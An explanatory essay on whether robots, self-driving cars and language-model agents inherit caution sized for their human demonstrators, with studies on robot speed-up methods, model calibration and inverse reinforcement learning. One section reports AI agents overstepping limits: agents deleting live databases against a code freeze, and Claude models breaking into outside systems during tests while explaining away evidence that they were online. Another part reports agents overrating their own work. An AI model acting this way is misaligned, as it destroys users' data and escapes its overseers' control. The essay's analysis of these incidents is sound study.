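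Around the same time, Waymo's cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, after a Waymo passed a bus that had its stop arm out. NHTSA thought other incidents were likely, since Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports that by December, the Austin school district had counted 20 incidents that school year. Claims Journal describes one case in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

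Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 for a software update that it said it had finished installing in November, but the violations continued. On 12 January 2026 another Waymo passed a bus in Austin while students were boarding, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 9 November NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, to find out whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo installed it.

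NHTSA says the fault could make a car pass a bus after slowing down or stopping. A car that does this has probably detected the bus or its signals and then wrongly decided that it may go. We don't know whether the more assertive style contributed. The first inquiry began two months before the Journal's report, but Waymo may have changed the style earlier.

Quick reactions do not make it safe to pass a school bus, because the bus can hide a child, as the SUV did in Santa Monica.

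Waymo's cars also had trouble with roadworks. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), two incidents led to the ban. Three Waymos entered a section of Highway 101 that was closed for construction, and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280.

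Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Highway 101 and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. It also stopped using freeways in its other markets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the company's second halt on California's freeways in 2026.

In these incidents, the cars seem to have misinterpreted the road rather than reacted too slowly. A person who sees cones, or a police car weaving across the lanes, usually knows to slow down or leave. Three Waymos entered the same closure, as one would expect of cars that make the same errors.

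### Waymo's crash record

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared the two in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

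Carrier Management (2026) reports that the result is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The crash rate was 76 per cent lower than for human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. This suggests that their following gaps are wide enough, though it cannot show whether they are wider than necessary. Other vehicles also ran into the back of Waymos 40 per cent less often, so the cars' braking does not seem to have surprised the drivers behind them very often.

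Waymo's own report, *From the road* (2026), covers more driving. It counts over 220 million miles up to March 2026, with 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Deaths alone are too rare for a firm comparison. The US rate is a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause only two or three deaths in 220 million miles.

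Others doubt that these figures are conclusive. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) argued in January that the evidence was still too weak. The IIHS study, published in July, partly addresses his objection but has limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo did not drive on freeways during the study period, where 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Robotaxis also often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them who could be injured. IIHS itself describes the benefit as shown "on a limited scale" and wants better national data.

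Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than human drivers is too low a standard, and that crash counts leave out cars that pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. A car that passes a school bus isn't counted if no child steps out. An injury count would also record the Santa Monica collision the same way whether the car had hit the girl at 6 miles per hour or at 14, and would record nothing if the car had approached at 15 and stopped in time.

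## Do robots inherit their teachers' slowness?

Engineers often teach a robot to handle objects by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records its movements. On ALOHA, a widely used two-armed system, an operator takes more than 15 seconds to cut a piece of tape and stick it to a box, and more than 22 to put a velcro shoe on a foot. *SPEEDTUNING* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can do either job in under five seconds with their own hands. A robot that copies the recordings faithfully will be as slow as the operator was.

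Robots make it easier to study a question that the driving studies left open. Engineers can time a person doing the same job with and without the robot to see how much of her slowness comes from the equipment. They can also run a copied movement at different speeds and count the failures at each.

### Why teleoperation is slow

*DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue et al., 2025) observes that even people with more than 100 hours of practice cannot work as fluently through a robot as with their own hands. The operator sees only part of the scene, usually feels nothing through the gripper, and has to steer an arm shaped differently from her own. If the video also lags behind the robot, she notices too late that the arm has gone too far, as *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) explains. She then waits for the video to catch up and moves the arm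 back.

Awkward controls slow people down too. Maniformer timed operators as they used a robot to move an object from the floor to a table behind the robot. The job typically took 35.7 seconds when operators had to move each part of the robot in turn with hand controllers. It took 16.7 seconds when the operator's headset steered the base and head, and software positioned the waist.

Operators are slow partly by choice. According to *VOLT* (2026), experts usually demonstrate slowly and cautiously because mistakes in the recordings make the learned policy worse. An operator loses little by taking a few extra seconds, but a dropped cup can spoil a recording.

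*A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 16 people, from novices to eye surgeons, with and without a robot. They had to touch five targets inside a simulated eye with the same instrument, which they held themselves in one condition and controlled through a robot in the other. By the fourth attempt, the task typically took 37.2 seconds by hand and 111.0 seconds through the robot. Nobody injured the simulated eye in either condition.

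The robot responded within a hundredth of a second, so delay was not the problem. But its joints could turn the instrument by at most 1.5 degrees per second, while people's hands reached 14.4. Hoxha and colleagues conclude that this limit was a major cause of the slowness. The gap between the two conditions also narrowed with practice, by about 27 seconds with each attempt, and was still narrowing at the end.

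Touch feedback gives operators better information, which can make them more careful instead of faster. The evidence on speed is mixed. In *A Wearable Pneumatic Device for Continuous, Closed-Loop, Bidirectional Tactile Interaction* (2026), operators who could feel their grip carried objects faster once they had grasped them. In *ViHaTeleop* (2026), touch feedback raised the success rate on all six tasks but saved time on only two, and handing an object from one hand to the other took 40 per cent longer. In *Effects of Wrist-Worn Haptic Feedback on Force Accuracy and Task Speed* (2025), operators pressed more accurately with feedback but moved more slowly, perhaps because they took time to check the force.

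Robots do inherit some of these habits. Maniformer trained policies on recordings that contained unnecessary detours, and the policies kept about 90 per cent of the extra distance but only 45 per cent of the operators' extra jerkiness.

### Speeding up a copied movement

Robots were outperforming their demonstrators well before current methods. In 2010, researchers guided the arms of a surgical robot through a two-handed knot, extracted a smooth path from several recordings, and had the robot repeat it at gradually increasing speeds while correcting its errors. They described the resulting speed and smoothness as superhuman. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes how a helicopter learned stunts from an expert pilot. The related paper *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* reports that the algorithm worked out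 the pilot's intended path from his demonstrations, and that the helicopter always flew better than those demonstrations.

Those robots followed a known path, but many newer policies choose their movements from camera images, so they are harder to speed up. If the arm moves faster, it may lag behind its instructions and end up in positions the recordings don't include.

DemoSpeedup changes the recordings before training the final policy. It first trains an ordinary policy at normal speed and samples many possible actions from it at each moment. The entropy of these actions measures how much they vary:

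$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$$

The entropy is 0 if the policy always picks the same action and 2.3 if it is equally likely to pick any of ten. Guo and colleagues assume that parts of the task with low entropy need precision, such as picking up a bottle, and that parts with high entropy don't, such as moving an empty gripper through the air. They then speed up the precise parts less than the others.

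The resulting policies were up to three times as fast. A robot that sorted yoghurt bottles finished in 20.4 seconds instead of 56.8, and succeeded 31 times out of 40 instead of 29. On a conveyor belt running at twice the speed used in the recordings, one type of policy succeeded 27 times out of 30 instead of 7.

However, low entropy may not always mean that a task needs precision. If every operator moves slowly towards a cup because the video lags, the policy will predict slow movement with low entropy, and DemoSpeedup will preserve some of that slowness even though the task doesn't require it.

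SAIL leaves the recordings at their original speed and changes how the robot carries out the learned policy. Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SAIL*, combine four components:

1. The policy keeps each new plan consistent with the last one, unless the arm has strayed too far from its path for the old plan to be useful.
2. It learns the positions the arm reached in the recordings instead of the ones the operator commanded, and a more precise controller follows them.
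3. The robot slows down for complicated movements or when the gripper is about to open or close.
4. It continues with its old plan while the computer works out the next one.

The last component limits the robot's speed. If a new plan takes 0.4 seconds to compute and contains eight usable steps, each step has to last at least 0.05 seconds, or the robot will run out of instructions. The robot therefore has its own delay, even though it no longer has the operator's.

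On seven real-world tasks, SAIL was 1.8 to 3.3 times as fast as the demonstrations. On six of them, it also scored higher than a simply sped-up policy on a measure that rewards quick successes and penalises failures. The exception was wiping a board, the task with the highest speed-up, where SAIL succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and the simpler policy in 9. SAIL folded a cloth in only 3 of 10 attempts. In simulation, a fast-moving arm sometimes threw a can out of the workspace.

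SpeedTuning finds a suitable speed by trial and error. It leaves the copied policy unchanged and trains a second policy to choose a speed multiplier $v$, using the reward

$$r = \alpha v^\beta + r_{\text{task}}$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. The number $\alpha$ sets how much speed is worth compared with success, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the reward for speed rises. Yuan and colleagues more than doubled the speed on all six of their tasks, with gains of over 2.4 times. A robot that poured almonds learned to open the container quickly, slow down to pour and speed up again to put the can back.

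Here the pace depends on the robot's own successes and failures and on how much an engineer values speed. The path still comes from the operator, so even a faster robot can repeat the operator's needless detours.

### Learning the pace from bare hands

In *EgoSpeedUp*, Domae and Yagi (2026) took the robot's path from teleoperation and its pace from people working with their bare hands. For each of two tasks, they recorded 80 demonstrations in which an operator steered a robot arm with a 3D mouse, and 40 in which a person did the job by hand. One task was to pick up a rope and straighten it. The other was to move a block into a tray with two more blocks stacked on top of it.

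They divided every recording into four phases. Both tasks began with approaching and grasping the object and ended with releasing it. Between those came straightening the rope or placing the blocks. For each phase $p$ of a robot recording, they compared its length $\ell^R_p$ with the lengths $\ell^H_{m,p}$ of the same phase in the $M = 40$ human recordings:

$$v_p = \max\left\{1,\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\ell^R_p}{\ell^H_{m,p}}\right\}$$

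If the robot took 60 steps to reach the rope and every person took 10, $v_p$ would be 6, and the policy would learn to make that approach six times as fast. The maximum prevents the method from slowing the robot down. The final policy needs only camera images and the robot's joint positions, so it can run without a human recording.

The table shows how often each policy succeeded in 20 attempts, and how long its successful attempts took on average.

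| Policy | Rope: successes | Rope: time | Blocks: successes | Blocks: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 12 | 14.8 s | 11 | 14.5 s |
| Everything 2× faster | 13 | 8.5 s | 9 | 8.0 s |
| Everything 4× faster | 11 | 5.9 s | 5 | 4.9 s |
| DemoSpeedup | 10 | 6.0 s | 6 | 5.3 s |
| EgoSpeedUp | 16 | 5.6 s | 17 | 12.9 s |

Across both tasks, EgoSpeedUp raised the success rate by 25 percentage points and cut the time for successful attempts by 36.5 per cent. The time fell by about 62 per cent for the rope but only about 11 per cent for the blocks.

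The results may be fragile. When Oh and colleagues used the median of the 40 ratios instead of the mean, the success rate fell from 82.5 to 62.5 per cent, not far above the original policy's 57.5 per cent. There is no obvious reason for such a small change to cause such a large drop. Each task was attempted only 20 times, so luck may account for some of the difference.

### Why the rope and the blocks need different speeds

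A person can straighten a rope by swinging it quickly, so in a typical rope recording EgoSpeedUp sped up the approach by a factor of about 6, the grasp by 3.6 and the straightening by 4.6. The operator's slow movements did not make the job safer, and may have made it harder by removing the swing that helps straighten the rope.

A tower of blocks can topple if its base accelerates too sharply, whether a person or a robot is carrying it. An arm needs four times the acceleration to follow the same path in half the time, and sixteen times to follow it in a quarter of the time. EgoSpeedUp roughly doubled the speed of the approach, when the gripper was empty, but made the later phases only about 1.2 times as fast.

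With the blocks, people were about 2.4 times as fast as the robot in real time. The factor of 1.2 is smaller because $v_p$ compares steps, and Oh and colleagues recorded people at 20 steps per second and the robot at 10. Bare hands could carry the tower much faster than the operator did, and even EgoSpeedUp's robot moved at only about half the pace of bare hands. The small factor therefore doesn't show that nearly all the slowness was necessary.

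That may have been fortunate, because the policy that did everything twice as fast succeeded with the blocks only 9 times out of 20, even though it was still slower than a bare hand in these phases. A gripper may not be able to balance a tower as fast as a hand can. The experiment does not test the full human pace, so it does not show how much of the remaining slowness the robot needed.

The original policy was slow but not especially safe. It failed to pick up the blocks properly in 6 of 20 attempts, compared with 2 for EgoSpeedUp. Guo and colleagues suggest that a faster policy can do better partly because it makes fewer decisions during a task, so small errors have fewer chances to build up. In one of their simulated tasks, doubling the speed throughout raised the success rate from 72 to 80 per cent, but tripling it reduced the rate to 47 per cent.

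### When speeding up fails

A robot may copy a fast movement without learning the skill that made it safe. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) tested this in *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* using ParcelStow, a simulation in which a humanoid robot picks up a small parcel, turns it and slides it into a box with a centimetre to spare on each side. A program that followed scripted positions recorded the demonstrations at between half and twice normal speed, changing the pace only after picking up the parcel.

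They then trained three imitators of the same design on these recordings, starting each from different random numbers. The table shows how often the imitators succeeded.

| Speed | Demonstrator | Imitator A | Imitator B | Imitator C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 100% | 70% | 62% |
| 1.5× | 99% | 91% | 58% | 44% |
| 2× | 84% | 53% | 36% | 14% |

At normal speed, imitator A appeared as capable as its demonstrator. At double speed it failed nearly three times as often, although its training had included that speed. Most of its failures came from misaligning the parcel as it went into the box. The arm's joints were moving far below their speed limits, so those limits do not explain the difference.

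More demonstrations did not solve the problem. As their number rose from 50 to 297, imitator A's success rate rose from 27 to 100 per cent at normal speed, but only from 46 to 53 per cent at double speed. At half speed, its success rate was 16 percentage points below the demonstrator's, so slowing down did not solve the problem either. These results come from one simulated task, and the demonstrator received different information than the imitators did, so the gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

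Training only on fast demonstrations can also fail. For *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) recorded people stacking cups with a handheld gripper. A policy trained on just the quickest quarter of the recordings succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts. A policy trained on all the recordings, retimed to match the quicker people, succeeded 29 times and took 3.5 seconds. With the original timing, the robot succeeded just as often but took 6.0 seconds. The slower recordings evidently contained useful examples of how to do the job, even though their pace was unnecessary.

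Sometimes the controller is at fault. In the same study, a robot using a standard controller folded a towel in only 4 of 30 attempts at the original pace. With a controller that planned within the arm's physical limits, the same policy succeeded 29 times. An engineer who saw only the first result might have blamed the policy or slowed the robot unnecessarily.

A single speed can also be wrong for parts of a phase. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) note in *RePace* that a speed that suits steady movement may be too high for alignment within the same phase. They use a language model to choose a speed for each short stretch of a recording. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) instead chooses the speed while the robot is working, by comparing the actions that the policy proposes at each available speed.

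### The teacher's limits and the task's

Robots need precision when they grasp something, so SAIL slows down whenever the gripper is about to close. But operators are also unusually hesitant at that moment. Moon and colleagues trained a model to predict how fast people would move along a given path, either by teleoperation or with a handheld gripper. Switching from the teleoperated pace to the handheld one made the arm 1.57 times as fast near grasps and releases, but only 1.28 times as fast in between. A good part of the slowness around a grasp therefore came from the teleoperation equipment, and a robot that slows down wherever its teacher did will keep some of that slowness.

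The operator pauses when the picture lags, takes time to switch between controls, and makes detours. These delays come from her own limits and those of her equipment, so an imitator without those limits gains nothing by copying them. The eye-surgery robot's speed limit, however, also applies to an imitator that controls the same robot. If engineers later installed the policy in a faster robot, the copied pace could become too cautious.

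Carrying a tower, pouring almonds and fitting a parcel into a box all require some slowness from any agent. The right amount depends on how much control the agent has, just as the best distance from an edge does. The ParcelStow demonstrator could usually insert the parcel at double speed, but its imitators often could not, so copying that speed was under-cautious for them.

Some of the slowness was the teacher's choice rather than a limit of hers or of the task. An operator may work slowly to avoid spoiling a recording, but the owner of a packing line might weigh speed against mistakes differently. When engineers set $\alpha$ in SpeedTuning, they replace her choice with their own. Recordings of people working with their bare hands show how fast people choose to go without the equipment, but those people may also be less worried about making a mistake.

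## Do language-model agents inherit caution sized for people?

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, most of it written by people. This is behaviour cloning with words as the actions. Companies then train the model further by showing it examples of good answers (instruction tuning), rewarding it when people rate its answers highly (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) and rewarding it for solving problems that a computer can mark. Many models now work as agents, which run commands and edit files for hours with little supervision.

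People often express caution in writing. Programmers write that a job will take two days, that a fix should work, or that they made a backup first. An agent that learned from such text may write code much faster than they do and understand it better or worse. Later training may preserve or remove the caution it copied. No controlled study has trained models on the same human text, given them different abilities and compared their caution, so the evidence is indirect.

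### Do models know what they can do?

An agent can fit its caution to its abilities only if it knows what they are. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

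The researchers then offered models nine contracts in a row. A solved task earned $1, a failed one cost $1, and the model could decline. Each model could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made more money, though it still overestimated its chances.

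The models tended to avoid risk, and their choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their own abilities. They took bad contracts because they overestimated those abilities.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found large errors on longer work too. Agents attempted 100 programming tasks, and a second agent running the same model reviewed each finished solution and estimated the chance that it worked.

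| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. But the GPT model's estimates dropped about as much for working solutions as for broken ones, so the instruction did not make it better at distinguishing the two.

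Models also misjudge their chances on problems no person has solved. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports on 87 open problems in geometric analysis. The model estimated its chance of success at 62 per cent on average, but solved nine of the problems. Its estimates were still useful for choosing what to try, since it solved three of the eight problems it rated between 80 and 89 per cent.

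Some errors go in the other direction. When Kaddour and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate its chance of success three quarters of the way through a task, its average answer was 17 per cent, below its actual success rate. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), models graded programs they had just written. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself a mark in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50, while Claude Opus 5 usually marked itself more than ten points too low.

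### Copied confidence and trained confidence

Models may have picked up the habit of overrating themselves from people, who do it too, as Svenson's survey of drivers found. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) mentions this possibility. Gao's argument about hidden knowledge suggests another way models could become overconfident. A programmer who writes "this fixes the bug" has often run the tests first but doesn't mention them, and a model can copy her sentence without running any tests.

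Later training is at least partly responsible, though. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models that have only learned to predict text are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning and RLHF make their calibration worse, even when they improve accuracy. One reason is that most benchmarks give no points for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a model with a 10 per cent chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt.

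*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. Its remedy is to have the model state its confidence $q$ and to score that as well:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right 30 per cent of the time, it loses an average of 0.57 points through the second term when it states 90 per cent confidence, but only 0.21 when it states 30 per cent. Training with this reward improved calibration.

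Copying human text therefore does not by itself make a model overconfident about short questions, but we can't assume the same for long programming tasks. A model that has only learned to predict text can rarely work as an agent, so researchers have no good baseline for measuring how further training changes its confidence on those tasks.

### Human minutes for machine seconds

Human text contains a lot of information about how long jobs take people but very little about how fast a particular model runs. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how long they would need for each of 68 tasks, then timed them. The tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's estimates were typically 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's 3.6 times, often because the models estimated how long a person would take.

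Copying may not fully explain this, because two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, also learned from human text but typically underestimated the time needed. GPT-5 also seemed to judge by how hard a task sounded. In 11 pairs of tasks where the one labelled harder finished sooner, GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task only twice.

Newer agents do better on longer work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko collected forecasts for 222 tasks, mostly in programming, computer use and research, and compared them with separate runs that had no time limit.

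| Agent | Median forecast | Median time taken | Forecasts that were too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% |

People usually underestimate how long their own work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. A model that copies human forecasts could still overestimate its own time, because a forecast that is too short for a person can be too long for a faster machine.

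A better test is to ask how long the same task would take different workers. In an earlier experiment with 4,100 sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models to estimate the time for themselves or for a skilled human professional. Claude Fable 5's estimates were about four times as long for the human as for itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol's were about three times as long. For rebuilding one large piece of software, Fable 5 estimated 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person.

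The models therefore don't simply repeat a human figure, but they may start from one and shorten it too little, especially on short tasks, where they claimed no advantage over people. The researchers did not establish the cause, but they suggest that models may learn typical times from timestamps in their training data or make assumptions about their own speed.

Misjudging how long tasks take could affect an agent's caution. An agent that expects a full set of tests to take an hour may skip them, even if they would finish in a minute. These studies did not measure whether agents do this.

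### Choices under risk

People often gamble to avoid a loss when they would not gamble for an equal gain. This is a central finding of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) found that language models often do the same, though how much risk they accept depends heavily on the scenario. A model loses nothing in an imaginary scenario, so the pattern most likely comes from human text.

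Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave 54 models and 547 people a survey about risky activities, a set of choices between a lottery and a sure payment, and real dilemmas that people had written, such as whether to start a new career. The 29 models that answered competently and consistently were slightly more cautious than the people, and their attitudes varied less. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, also found that both models they tested were more risk-averse than the human participants.

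Language models do not always show human-like caution. When the prize was only $10, many of the models in Fish and colleagues' study calculated which lottery option paid more on average and chose it. The models' survey answers predicted how risky their advice was, but their lottery choices did not.

Later training seems to alter these attitudes. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models took more extreme positions and varied less than models that had only learned to predict text. Fish and colleagues noticed that models from the same company tended to have similar scores. Differences in companies' later training may explain this, although companies also train on different text.

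Even a typical human attitude to risk may not suit an agent. Someone who needs to pay the rent may sensibly prefer a sure $400 to an even chance of $1,000. But if a company's agents face 10,000 independent choices like this, taking the gamble each time would earn about $5 million, and the total would very rarely differ from that by more than $150,000. Copying the person's choice would earn $4 million, about $1 million less.

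### Acting first and correcting later

A person at a computer often acts first and corrects mistakes afterwards. This usually works because she acts slowly, sees the result of each step and can stop before the next. If an agent acts $n$ times a second and nobody notices a mistake for $t$ seconds, about $n \times t$ actions go wrong. A clerk might take ten seconds to notice that she had deleted the wrong file. In that time, a program that deletes 1,000 files a second would delete 10,000.

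The program could check its work sooner than the clerk, but it may not have learned to. A record of her commands shows each deletion but not that she looked at the screen before making the next one. A model trained on such records can learn to copy the commands without checking the screen between them.

In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. The agent later wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds" and told him he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

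Careful programmers respect a code freeze, so copying their caution would have prevented the deletion. The agent disobeyed an instruction, and its speed left Lemkin no time to intervene. It wrote that it had panicked, but it may have been imitating how people apologize. Replit responded by limiting what the agent could access. It separated test databases from live ones, improved the tools for restoring data and began work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not act.

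Correcting mistakes later works only if the first mistake is small, and sometimes a single action does serious damage. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent did this with one command, according to the company's founder in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records an outage of 30 hours. A person who typed the same command slowly would have done the same damage.

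Agents can also do harm over many hours. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error left them online. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, with no human involvement.

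Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When researchers edited the record to make the evidence clearer, the model wrote that it might do real harm but generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

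People also explain away evidence that would interrupt their work, so human text may have contributed to this behaviour. Anthropic examined the models' training and found no single cause. Biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, which suggests this stage did not directly reward it. Adding training aimed at good behaviour made it less common. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

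In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found that it could not, and then broke into outside systems. An employee who suspected that an exercise had gone wrong could have stopped work and called the organiser.

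## Can a person's values be told apart from their limits?

To correct a copied margin, an engineer has to know how much of it came from the demonstrator's values and how much from her limits. Recordings of the demonstrator's behaviour usually aren't enough to determine this, even in a case as simple as the edge model.

### One margin, several explanations

Suppose a person aims to stop $x$ = 3.46 metres from the edge. As before, each metre of margin costs her $c$ = 1 unit, a fall costs her $L$, and her error has a standard deviation of $s$ metres. If she chose the best margin for herself, we can work backwards to $L$:

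$$L = c\,s\sqrt{2\pi}\;e^{x^2/2s^2}$$

If her error is 1 metre, her margin implies that she counts a fall as a loss of 1,000 units. If her error is 0.9 metres, the same margin implies a loss of about 3,700 units, so a 10 per cent mistake about her skill nearly quadruples her apparent dread of falling. If it is 0.5 metres, the implied loss is about 3 × 10¹⁰ units, so she would rather stay a metre further back 30 billion times than fall once.

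Engineers now give these values to a machine with an error of 0.1 metres. The table shows the margin it would choose under each explanation, as well as the margin for a machine that has a 1-metre error on one attempt in a hundred.

| Person's error | Inferred loss from a fall | Machine's margin | Machine's margin with rare lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1,000 | 0.41 m | 1.66 m |
| 0.9 m | 3,700 | 0.44 m | 2.32 m |
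| 0.5 m | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.72 m | 6.11 m |

Without lapses, the machine's margin hardly depends on which explanation is right. The inferred loss grows about 30 million times, but the margin doesn't even double. Combining the formulas for the demonstrator $d$ and the imitator $i$ gives

$$x_i = s_i\sqrt{\left(\frac{x_d}{s_d}\right)^2 + 2\ln\frac{s_d}{s_i}}$$

Neither $L$ nor $c$ appears in this formula. The engineers only need to know how many times larger the person's margin is than her error, and how her error compares with the machine's. If errors follow a bell curve, a few extra centimetres of margin can offset an enormous increase in the harm from a fall.

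If the person really counts a fall as 1,000 units, a machine that stops at 0.72 metres wastes about 0.3 units per attempt, while one that copies her 3.46 metres wastes 3. Too little caution is a far worse mistake. If she really counts a fall as 3 × 10¹⁰ units and the machine stops at 0.41 metres, it falls only once in 43,000 attempts, but by her standards it loses an average of about 740,000 units per attempt.

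The inferred loss matters more when the machine makes different kinds of errors from the person. If the machine has rare lapses, its margin ranges from 1.66 to 6.11 metres, depending on the inferred loss. If its chance of overshooting fell only with the cube of the distance, the margin under the last explanation would be 75 times as wide as under the first.

The 10 per cent mistake about skill also matters more for choices other than how far to stand from the edge. Suppose a railing costs 2,000 units and would prevent exactly one fall. It is worth buying if a fall is as bad as losing 3,700 units, but not if it is as bad as losing 1,000, so the mistake determines whether the machine buys it. And if the machine is heavy enough to crush someone below, we cannot learn from her margin how she would weigh that harm, because she could never have caused it.

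### Many rewards fit one behaviour

Ng and Russell described all the reward functions that fit a given behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that a person always acts optimally and does the same thing whenever she is in the same situation. There are finitely many situations and actions, and the observer knows how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. The reward depends only on the situation. A list of rewards $R$ then fits her behaviour exactly when

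$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Here $a_1$ is whatever she does in each situation, and $P_a$ lists the chances of moving between situations if she does $a$ instead. The inverse matrix adds up the rewards she can expect from each situation onwards, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. The condition means that no other action would lead to a better future on average. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives this condition from the definition of an optimal policy.

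A reward of zero everywhere always meets the condition, because it makes no action better than any other. A driver who cares about nothing might also keep a two-second gap. Doubling every reward makes no difference either, but that is harmless because the best plan stays the same.

A person who always takes her best action doesn't show how much better it is than the others. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore consider someone who takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones, in a known pattern. Suppose the observer knows exactly how often she takes each action, how random her choices are, how much she discounts the future and how her environment works. For any function $v$ the observer cares to pick, the reward

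$$f(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces exactly the same behaviour. In this formula $s$ is a situation, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is how often she takes action $a$ in it, $\lambda$ is the randomness of her choices, and $T$ gives the chances of reaching each next situation $s'$.

The function $v$ represents how good a person expects her future to be from each situation. Her behaviour reveals only the combined appeal of an action's immediate and later effects. A driver who hangs back may enjoy the open road ahead, or she may be trying to avoid a crash later.

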